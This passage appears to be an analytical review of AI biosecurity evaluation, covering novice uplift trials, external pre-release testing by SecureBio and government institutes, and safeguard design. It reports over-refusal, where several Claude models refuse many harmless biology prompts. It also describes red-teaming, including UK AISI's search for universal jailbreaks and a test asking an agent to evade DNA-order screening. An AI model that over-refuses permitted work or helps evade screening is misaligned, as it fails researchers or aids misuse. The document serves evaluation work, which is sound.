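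Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI assistance makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. The combined estimate suggests that AI assistance probably gives a modest benefit and is unlikely to make success more than about 2.6 times as likely on average.

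The model group also got further before failing. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This could matter outside a trial, where someone who is most of the way through a task can keep working after eight weeks.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Because the internet group had only five successes, the model group would have needed 13, more than two and a half times the rate, to pass the trial's statistical test. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results therefore make a very large effect unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

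Both groups did better than expected at cell culture, which experts had thought would be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. But the participants may have been unusually able. Most were undergraduates, and those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115 on a scale where the general average is 100.

### Bad advice as well as unpractised hands

Some of the evidence is consistent with the explanation that the models knew the biology but the participants lacked the manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

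But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' chats and notebooks, concentrating on the third task, the only one on which the model group did worse. Part of that task was choosing which of the supplied materials to use, a decision that needed no manual skill.

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several options, only some of which were correct. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used a wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 did.

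The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implies. The higher figure may overstate how well people in general would do at this stage, because those who chose the right materials may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, about half of those who requested materials had made a mistake that manual skill could not have fixed.

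### Biology problems at a computer

Models helped novices much more in a study with no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and not using them. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long task, either with models or without. Most of the models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

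Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the VCT, SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, novices' average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7% with models, and on its test about human pathogens, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the VCT, for example, they scored more than five points above the experts' average. The comparison favours the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30. But novices without models had the same 90-minute limit and did far worse than the experts, so time alone can't explain the result.

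Even with a model's help, the novices often did worse than a model working alone. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, they scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. Either the participants didn't get the models' best answers, or they got them and then changed or rejected them. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

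The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This could mean that people and models sometimes do better together, but a few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, which may have helped.

Models made no clear difference on a long virology problem. Participants with models averaged 53.4%, and those without averaged 58.2%. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the problem was based on, and they suspect this removed much of the models' advantage. If so, much of the help models give novices on such problems is in finding the right source.

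The study is less rigorous than the laboratory trial. The ten people who answered the written questions, who account for most of the tests, took turns in a fixed order rather than at random. Everyone was paid by the hour, and most of the people answering written questions got no bonus for correct answers, so they may not have tried as hard as someone with a strong motive.

### When fourfold is a little and when it is a lot

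Zhang and colleagues estimate that models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times than to 4.16. Their interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures) instead of the success rates. The two measures are close when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common.

Even a true fourfold increase in success means little without the starting rate. The table compares two invented tasks, one hard and one easier. For each task, 100 novices make an attempt without a model and another 100 make one with it. The model makes success four times as likely on both tasks.

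| Invented task | Without model | With model | Ratio of rates | Extra successes per 100 people | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2% | 8% | 4 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Easier | 20% | 80% | 4 | 60 | 16 |

With the model's help, 92 of the 100 people still fail at the hard task, but most succeed at the easier one, which most could not do without it. By the test that Hong and colleagues used, the difference between two and eight successes on the hard task would just miss significance, while the difference between 20 and 80 on the easier one would be clearly significant.

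The two studies look less contradictory when their results are compared in percentage points. In the laboratory, models raised the success rate in cell culture by 13.6 points, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. At the computer, they raised accuracy by about 12 points. The relative improvement was much larger at the computer, mainly because novices without a model scored only 5% there, compared with a 55% success rate in cell culture. However, cell culture was the models' best result in the laboratory, and they produced no measurable improvement across the core tasks as a whole.

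Developers can't assume that a model would raise the success rate on a dangerous task by as many percentage points as it does on a safe one, because far fewer people would succeed at the dangerous task without help. The ratio of the success rate with the model to the rate without it is easier to apply to the dangerous task, but only if the model multiplies a tiny chance of success by as much as a moderate one, and no trial has tested that. Reporting both success rates alongside the ratio would at least show readers what they are comparing.

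### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial of o1 at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab attempted a basic three-day procedure that is common in biological research. Five had o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

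On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it (the internet group). If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear about a quarter of the time. Most failures came on the second day, when three of the four people remaining in the internet group dropped out, as did two of the five with o1.

Participants who failed could try once more. After the second attempt, four of the five with o1 had succeeded. The total for the internet group is unclear because the paper reports three successes but describes only two, one on each attempt. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to prompt the model, so the results do not show what participants could have done unaided.

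The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions they used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, and it kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but participants complained that reading its long answers slowed their work.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a procedure that almost nobody can complete without AI, since researchers can't measure uplift if the control group succeeds anyway. In Active Site's trial, the tasks were so hard that almost nobody in either group finished. A good task is one that most people can complete only with a model, but researchers can't easily identify one before running the trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest splitting the work into segments, so that someone who fails the first can still attempt the second.

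They go further and argue that uplift studies should describe how people use AI instead of seeking statistical significance. That is sensible with ten participants, but OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether a model's help is "meaningful", and a developer cannot judge that without some estimate of the effect's size.

### Trials by OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers have mostly tested whether models help people write plans. These tests take days instead of months and require no laboratory. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

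Other early trials had similar results, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists many of them in a table. In a RAND study published in 2024, 15 small teams planned attacks with or without a model, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts also found no significant uplift.

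Results changed with the Claude 4 models in 2025. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Their plans also had substantially fewer errors serious enough to make a plan fail.

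The internet group's score limits how high these ratios can go. Assuming scores run from zero to a fixed maximum, a ratio of 2.53 is possible only if the internet group scored below about 40%. If it had scored 60%, even a perfect plan would have given a ratio of 1.67. Ratios can therefore shrink from one trial to the next because the internet group did better, even if the newer model is more helpful.

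Anthropic has since run trials with specialists, and reported that Claude Opus 4.5 raised the scores of biologists with PhDs 1.97-fold on a virology planning task. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a trial in which 33 such biologists averaged 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it. The difference was significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

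The trial of Mythos Preview is one of the few published with a 2026 model, and it involved experts, whom laboratory trials have neglected. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices. It also concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital work than for laboratory work.

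The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the US developer Reflection AI, describes a small planning study in which novices used either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a model from another developer. The study found no statistically significant difference between the two models. Such a comparison can show whether releasing one model would add to what people can already get from the other, but it does not measure how much either model helps compared with using the internet alone.

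### Why the results differ

The type of task probably explains most of the difference. At a computer, a novice can copy a model's answer and get full credit without understanding it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with models wrote answers more than twice as long as the other participants did, and the researchers think the text often came straight from the models. In a laboratory, a novice still has to carry out the model's instructions.

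The age of the models may help explain why planning trials found little benefit in 2023 and 2024 but clear gains from 2025. Anthropic interprets its own results this way, although the trials also differed in their participants and grading. Model age does not explain why the computer study and the Active Site trial had such different results, since both relied heavily on models from the first half of 2025.

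Skill in using models is another possible factor. In the Active Site trial, participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to show the model a failed experiment. However, the people who used models most, or uploaded the most images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The amount of use does not measure skill, though, and someone who is struggling may ask more questions.

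Effort is harder to assess. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and did not let them study the subject between sessions. Someone determined to cause harm could study at any time and might practise for a year. But most people would give up long before that, and the participants had the advantage of a supervised laboratory and paid time to use it.

The trials also measured different things. Hong and colleagues' main result depends on whether participants finished three difficult tasks, whereas graders in a planning trial can give partial credit for every sensible step. Someone who did 80% of the work correctly would fail by the first measure but score well by the second. A weapon that is 80% finished may do no harm, which is a good reason to use the stricter measure, but it requires many more participants.

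### Reassurance, or a measurement of old models

The laboratory result is reassuring in some ways, because 73 of the 77 people with models did not complete the core tasks even though Active Site had removed many of the obstacles a real attacker would face. It provided the building, equipment and materials, let people work openly, and never asked them to join the separate tasks into one project. The models also had no classifiers to block their answers.

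The trial had a time limit, though, and the risk depends more on the most capable novices than on the average one. Nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks within eight weeks, five of them without any AI. This suggests that a small share of beginners can learn difficult laboratory skills quickly. It doesn't show that they could have made a dangerous virus, since the tasks were harmless, separate and in places simplified. The trial was also too small to show much about how models affect what these beginners can do.

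There are also good reasons to think newer models would do better. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025 and cope much better with badly written questions. Scores on the VCT have risen substantially since o3. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

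A rough calculation shows how much difference better advice might make. Suppose all 60 people in the model group who requested materials for the third task had used the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. The group's success rate would have been 32%, about 1.75 times the internet group's 18%, instead of slightly below 18%. Most of the group would still have failed, and the 32% is probably too high because those who went wrong on the computer may also have been weaker in the laboratory.

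Newer models still make mistakes that a novice would struggle to catch. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan a common type of genetic engineering from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, but it passed only 27.0% of the tasks that required a complete plan, and 14 of the 50 remained unsolved after ten attempts. Most failures were near misses that an experienced biologist would have caught with a routine check. A novice would not know to do that check, but models might soon learn to do it for them.

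For decisions about current models, the second reading is stronger. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, and a developer could reasonably have used it to argue that those models fell short of the High threshold. The result is too old to support the same argument for a model released at the end of 2026. But its age does not show that uplift is now large, because better answers have not always led to better laboratory work.

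Only new trials can settle this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and says it took a team of four more than a year. The cost is comparable to that of developing some leading biology tests, and small next to an AI developer's budget. The time is a bigger problem. The trial ended in August 2025, but its results didn't appear until February 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

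One solution is to keep the task fixed and compare each new model with an older one. METR tried this in a pilot outside biology, in which people had eight hours to make a computer program run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Active Site could separate the effect of better models from differences between volunteers by rerunning its tasks with an internet group, a group using mid-2025 models and a group using current ones.

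Active Site wants such studies to happen regularly, because people's skill at using AI will change as the models change. Reflection AI is already running laboratory trials.

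## Having outside evaluators test the model before release

OpenAI judges its own test results even though it wants to release the model. Outside evaluators, who have less to gain from the release, provide a second opinion. They usually have a few weeks at most, which is too short for a laboratory trial with volunteers, so they rely on written tests, tasks for AI agents and long conversations with the model.

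The Frontier Model Forum (2025) suggests that outsiders can confirm a developer's claims, apply independent methods and supply extra expertise. The independent methods may matter most. Suppose a developer's tests miss 20% of serious problems. An outsider who repeats those tests will miss the same problems. If the outsider instead uses weaker tests that miss half of all serious problems, the two sets together will miss only 10%, provided that what one set misses is independent of what the other misses.

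OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes other ways the company uses outsiders. Before releasing gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach the High threshold. Few outside groups could have repeated such a large experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results, and changed the procedure in response. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it had a panel of experts work through biological scenarios of their own with a helpful-only model. The panel scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. These scores are informed opinions about uplift, which are easier to collect than measurements but less reliable.

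An evaluator needs access to several versions of the model. A helpful-only version shows what the model can do. A version with its trained refusals intact but the classifiers off shows whether the model will refuse dangerous requests without them. The production version, with all safeguards on, shows what the public will get. The evaluator also needs enough time to test every version and the freedom to publish its findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should know how such tests go wrong and should not own shares in the company they are evaluating.

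### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio delivered its first findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and sent its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

The most important finding concerned DNA orders. Companies that make DNA for laboratories screen these orders to avoid supplying dangerous sequences. In one of its tests, SecureBio asks an AI agent to help get round this screening, and a safe model should refuse.

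| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Trained refusals | Classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version with classifiers off | Yes | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version with classifiers off | Yes | Off | 100% |
| Three versions with production safeguards | Yes | On | 100% |
| Helpful-only | Removed | Off | 0% |

Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in this test with their classifiers off. SecureBio could see that the 2.1% was a step backwards because it had run the same test before. It reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied the version that refused everything.

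An ordinary user would not have noticed the difference, because the classifiers blocked every request throughout. The trained refusals matter if someone gets past the classifiers or if OpenAI turns them off for a customer with trusted access. In either case, almost nothing would have stopped the first version from helping. The model could also do the task fairly well, since the helpful-only version scored 69.8% on it.

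In some of the 97.9% of cases that the model didn't refuse, it steered the work towards something safer, although SecureBio thought the resulting advice could still be misused. The refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show how often the model gave dangerous help.

Outside testing appears to have changed the model before release. The updated version arrived a week after SecureBio's first findings, and SecureBio describes the update as following from its report. OpenAI may have already noticed the problem, or might have caught it later. The whole assessment, from first access to final report, took 18 days.

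This problem could be handled quickly because SecureBio had an automated test ready, the result was unambiguous, and OpenAI already knew how to make a model refuse such requests. Evidence that the model could greatly help novices in a laboratory would have taken much longer to gather, and OpenAI could hardly have fixed that problem in a week. So the case is weak evidence that 18 days is enough for the harder questions.

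Even a perfect score on a repeated test also leaves some uncertainty. If a model refuses all of 100 independent requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. A developer might also fix the behaviour on requests like those in the test and leave it unchanged elsewhere. SecureBio keeps a separate, private set of tasks, forbids developers to train on its tests and gives them only summary scores. These precautions make it harder to raise a model's score without improving its underlying behaviour.

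### What SecureBio could test in April

Seven months earlier, SecureBio had much less to work with when it assessed GPT-5.5. It had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the classifiers off throughout. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in total talking to the models.

SecureBio did not have a helpful-only version of the model, so it could not always tell whether the model was unable to do something or was refusing to do it. The model refused so much of a protein-design test that few usable answers remained. In other tests it declined a request and then gave part of the answer, so counting its refusals would have made it look safer than it was.

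SecureBio had no production version to test, so it could not tell how often the released product would refuse requests. It also said that it did not systematically test whether a determined user could bypass the safeguards. Its scientists found that the model usually offered general direction but withheld practical detail. They thought the missing detail would probably limit the model's usefulness to novices, but that the model could still help experienced people.

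SecureBio had access to a helpful-only version of the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but ran one of its safeguard tests, BioTIER, only after Sol's limited release in June. BioTIER checks whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions while still answering harmless ones. Sol answered 99% of the safe questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with over 90% for the best models. The result came too late to affect the limited release, although it could still inform a wider one.

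The November assessment was longer than April's, but the range of model versions SecureBio could test mattered more. Comparing the same model with and without each kind of safeguard revealed a fault that the classifiers would have hidden.

### Government testers in Britain and the United States

In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute began trying to defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on many different requests. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute had unusually deep access to helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policies on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also turned off its account-banning system so that the testers could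 keep going.

The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, its enforcement and the training of its classifiers. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker during the attempt.

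Real attackers don't get this kind of help, so a successful attack by the institute doesn't show that an ordinary criminal could do the same. It is more reassuring when the institute struggles despite the help. However, this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting its safeguards as much improved.

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By September 2025 it had been evaluating OpenAI's models, including their chemical and biological capabilities, for more than a year. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that CAISI's predecessor had tested early versions of o3 for biological capabilities.

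In May 2026 CAISI extended its testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations across all subjects, some on models still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and specialists from other parts of government can take part in the evaluations.

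The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which a nonprofit would struggle to offer. Officials with secret intelligence about possible attackers may choose better tests, but they may be unable to publish what they learn. OpenAI has described CAISI's discovery of security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in some detail, but has described CAISI's biology work only in general terms. Outsiders can therefore learn more about how SecureBio reached its conclusions than about how CAISI did.

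### Testing by permission

Outside testing depends mostly on the developer's goodwill. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that access varies from company to company, that companies often decide what evaluators will test, and that companies have no duty to act on the findings. OpenAI acted on SecureBio's report in November, but if it had released the first version anyway, SecureBio could only have objected.

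Contracts can also limit what evaluators publish. In 2025 OpenAI released excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need written approval before publishing their research, and they must treat unreleased models' outputs as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators have published reports after this review. But under such terms, an evaluator that found a serious problem could not warn the public before release without the developer's consent. SecureBio's public report on GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 2 December, 15 days after the model did.

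Even when an evaluator has broad access, a developer can keep much of the evidence from the public. A recent example from outside biology is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, which is useful to readers, but they still can't check the reasoning.

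Outside evaluators may also have a financial conflict of interest. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result, but an evaluator might still soften a report to keep a client. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work and no standard for what such evaluators should see.

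Evaluators who work inside a company could start testing earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is too late, because some dangers arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Apollo, which tests models for deception, is mainly worried about models that escape human control. The argument partly applies to biology, since someone could steal or misuse a model before its release.

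In November OpenAI signed up Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but argued that OpenAI gave them less than the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. None of the four specialises in biosecurity, so for now their work does little to replace assessments like SecureBio's.

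### A standard for evaluators, and proposals for a law

Some evaluators have tried to protect their independence by agreeing on common terms. SecureBio helped write the AEF-1 standard with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum and applies it to every assessment. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, discloses which versions it received, and says publicly if its access was too limited. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. It also discloses any funding and never accepts money that depends on the results.

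Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot have a result removed because it is unflattering. SecureBio also withholds material that could help someone cause harm. It states whether any omission affects its conclusions.

AEF-1 deals well with the worry that an evaluator will quietly go along with its client. It does less about access, because it binds the evaluator, not the developer. A company that dislikes the terms can refuse them or hire a less demanding evaluator. SecureBio can then decline the work or publish a complaint, which a company that cares about its reputation may want to avoid.

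Better reporting would also help readers judge what a test shows. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting checklist for developers, with contributors from both SecureBio and METR. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state whether they are measuring ability, testing safeguards or comparing models, and exactly which version they tested. Without those details, readers of the November case could take the 2.1% as a measure of the released product and think it far more dangerous than it was. They would also miss the fault if they saw only the production result.

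SecureBio wants the US government to go further and require independent biology tests for any model it buys or deploys. Under its proposal, developers that submitted their models for testing and dealt with the risks would receive some protection from lawsuits. At present, a developer may avoid looking for problems because it worries that an outside report will become evidence against it in court. Legal protection would remove that reason and encourage companies to fix the problems that testing finds.

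A purchasing rule would be easier to introduce than a law covering every model, but it would not apply to developers that don't sell to the government. The legal protection would need careful drafting, because if a cheap, superficial test were enough to qualify, companies would have an incentive to choose one, and people harmed by a model could lose a claim for little gain in safety. SecureBio has an interest in compulsory testing, which would increase demand for organisations like it.

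Virginia took a smaller step with a 2026 law that directs a state commission to study a scheme in which developers could volunteer their models for checks by expert bodies and receive a seal of approval if they passed. Neither this scheme nor SecureBio's proposal specifies who should decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and SecureBio leaves that question to policymakers.

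## Choosing safeguards and deciding who gets fuller access

If tests suggest that a model could give dangerous help, the developer has to decide what to block and for whom. A single safeguard is rarely enough. In one of SecureBio's tests, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost nothing when its classifiers were off, but the classifiers blocked every request when turned on. It is harder to set safeguards that still let hospitals and laboratories get useful answers.

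### What each safeguard does

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) groups safeguards by purpose. Some limit the information stored in a model. Before training, a developer can use keyword searches and automated classifiers to filter out documents that would mainly help someone build a weapon.

Training a model to refuse changes how it responds but leaves its knowledge in place. The developer trains the model on examples of good refusals and of helpful, harmless answers, then rewards the kinds of responses people prefer.

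Classifiers are separate from the model, so a developer can retrain them without changing it. Running them slows the response, and they can wrongly flag a legitimate scientific question as dangerous.

Developers can also monitor accounts over time. A question that looks innocent alone may look suspicious beside a month of others from the same account, and the developer can then investigate, restrict or ban the user. The Forum points out that suspicious behaviour is hard to define without invading privacy or flagging honest researchers.

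Trusted access, which depends on checking who users are and why they want the model, has precedents in human genomics. These checks can determine which other safeguards apply, since a developer may relax the model's refusals for a laboratory it has vetted.

### Why developers combine them

The Forum argues that layers of imperfect safeguards work best when they fail for different reasons. If a classifier is trained on the same examples that taught the model to refuse, it might miss the same requests and so add little protection. Several layers also protect against errors in the risk assessment, because a safeguard that seemed unnecessary may turn out to be needed if the developer has underestimated the model.

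Each extra layer of safeguards wrongly blocks more honest requests. If two layers each block 5% of honest requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they block 9.75%.

Because malicious users are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more honest requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 10 out of a million biology requests come from people who mean harm, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will stop about 10 harmful requests and 10,000 honest ones. A blocked user is therefore still very unlikely to mean harm, and a developer that banned people for a single block would mostly ban scientists and students.

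### Where to draw the line

Suppose a fraction *p* of the people who ask a certain kind of question mean harm, answering someone who means harm does expected damage *H*, and answering an honest person is worth *B*. Blocking the question is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. If *H* is a million times *B*, a developer should block the question once more than about one person in a million means harm. *H* is small when the answer is easy to find elsewhere, so it makes sense to answer textbook questions even though a few of the people asking may mean harm.

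Nobody knows the value of *p* or *H* for any real question. But a developer can lower *p* by vetting users, and can reduce what honest users lose by passing a blocked question to a weaker model instead of refusing it.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detects a question in a restricted area, the system sends it to an Opus model with less biological ability. The launch drew a backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company expected to frustrate biologists, but that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

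The company gives two examples of why the line is hard to draw. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked work on toxins would have blocked that project.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote its rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail and asking experts to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new examples based on them. In its tests, the August update cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement includes no figure for how many it misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much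 of the reduction came from greater accuracy rather than leniency.

Under the new boundary, two people at the same teaching hospital can have different access. A doctor can ask Fable 5 for help interpreting laboratory results or with a wider range of clinical tasks, while a colleague who works on virology, toxicology or the design of new molecules still gets the weaker model.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

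A fair test of a model's safeguards has to measure both how often it answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, because a developer can make it do well on either measure alone by having it refuse everything or nothing. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureBio's attempt at such a test. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review.

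| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Topics closest to catastrophic misuse | 249 | Nobody in ordinary use |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

When serving the general public, a model should refuse the 398 prompts in the first two tiers, which this section calls high-risk, and answer the other 144. The team gave every prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. A response counted as an answer if it supplied the substance of what the prompt asked for, even if it included warnings or left parts out. The team didn't check whether answers were correct, so the scores measure willingness to answer, not how useful the answers would be. The team also didn't try to bypass the safeguards, so a high score doesn't show that a model would withstand a determined user.

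The models refused from 5.6% to 96.4% of the high-risk prompts. They differed much less on the harmless ones. Most models answered more than 98% of these, and the lowest rate was 76.3%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both the highest refusal score and the lowest score on harmless prompts. On average, it answered about 14 of the 398 prompts it should have refused and refused about 34 of the 144 it should have answered. Several other Claude models refused over 90% of the high-risk prompts while still answering between 86% and 89% of the harmless ones. Caution therefore leads to some refusals of harmless prompts, but the number varies with how well the developer has distinguished them from high-risk ones.

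The 76.3% is also higher than the rate at which Sonnet 4.6 would refuse an ordinary biologist, because ten of the 24 themes in the harmless tier are deliberately close to the boundary, and most of its mistakes were on those themes. Teachers and students may have more reason to complain, because Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

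The refusal score is also flawed because it combines two tiers of prompts that call for different treatment. A model set up for verified researchers should refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts and answer the 149 on dual-use research, for a score of 62.6%. A model that refused 62.6% of each tier would get the same score while answering about 93 of the most dangerous prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66%, and Reflection AI reports 64.6% for its Beam model, the second-highest of the 13 models it compared. Readers can't tell from either score which kind of model it describes, so developers should publish a separate score for each tier.

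### Safeguards that change after release

Marshall and colleagues reran the test on four leading models in July 2026, and three had changed substantially since May. SecureBio now repeats BioTIER regularly. The table combines the July results with those for two newer models in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

| Model | Runs compared | High-risk prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
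|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May and July | 94.9%, then 95.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May and July | 45.5%, then 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| GPT-5.5 | May and July | 67.2%, then 52.3% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.20 | May and July | 80.2%, then 68.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October and early November | 88.5%, then about 80% | About 97–99% throughout |
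| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October and 5 November | About 99% both times | 37.3%, then 56.7% |

In one week, Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering about 54 of the 144 harmless prompts to about 82, while still refusing almost every high-risk one. SecureBio traced the increase to fewer blocks by the surrounding system, not to fewer refusals by the model. Anthropic had said that it was reducing false alarms from its classifiers, and outside testers would expect to see this pattern if that work succeeded.

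Even after the improvement, Opus 5.5 answered fewer harmless prompts than any of the 52 models in the original study. Marshall and colleagues had described excessive refusal as a problem in a minority of models, which was fair for the models they tested. That is less reassuring if the minority consists of the newest and most capable models.

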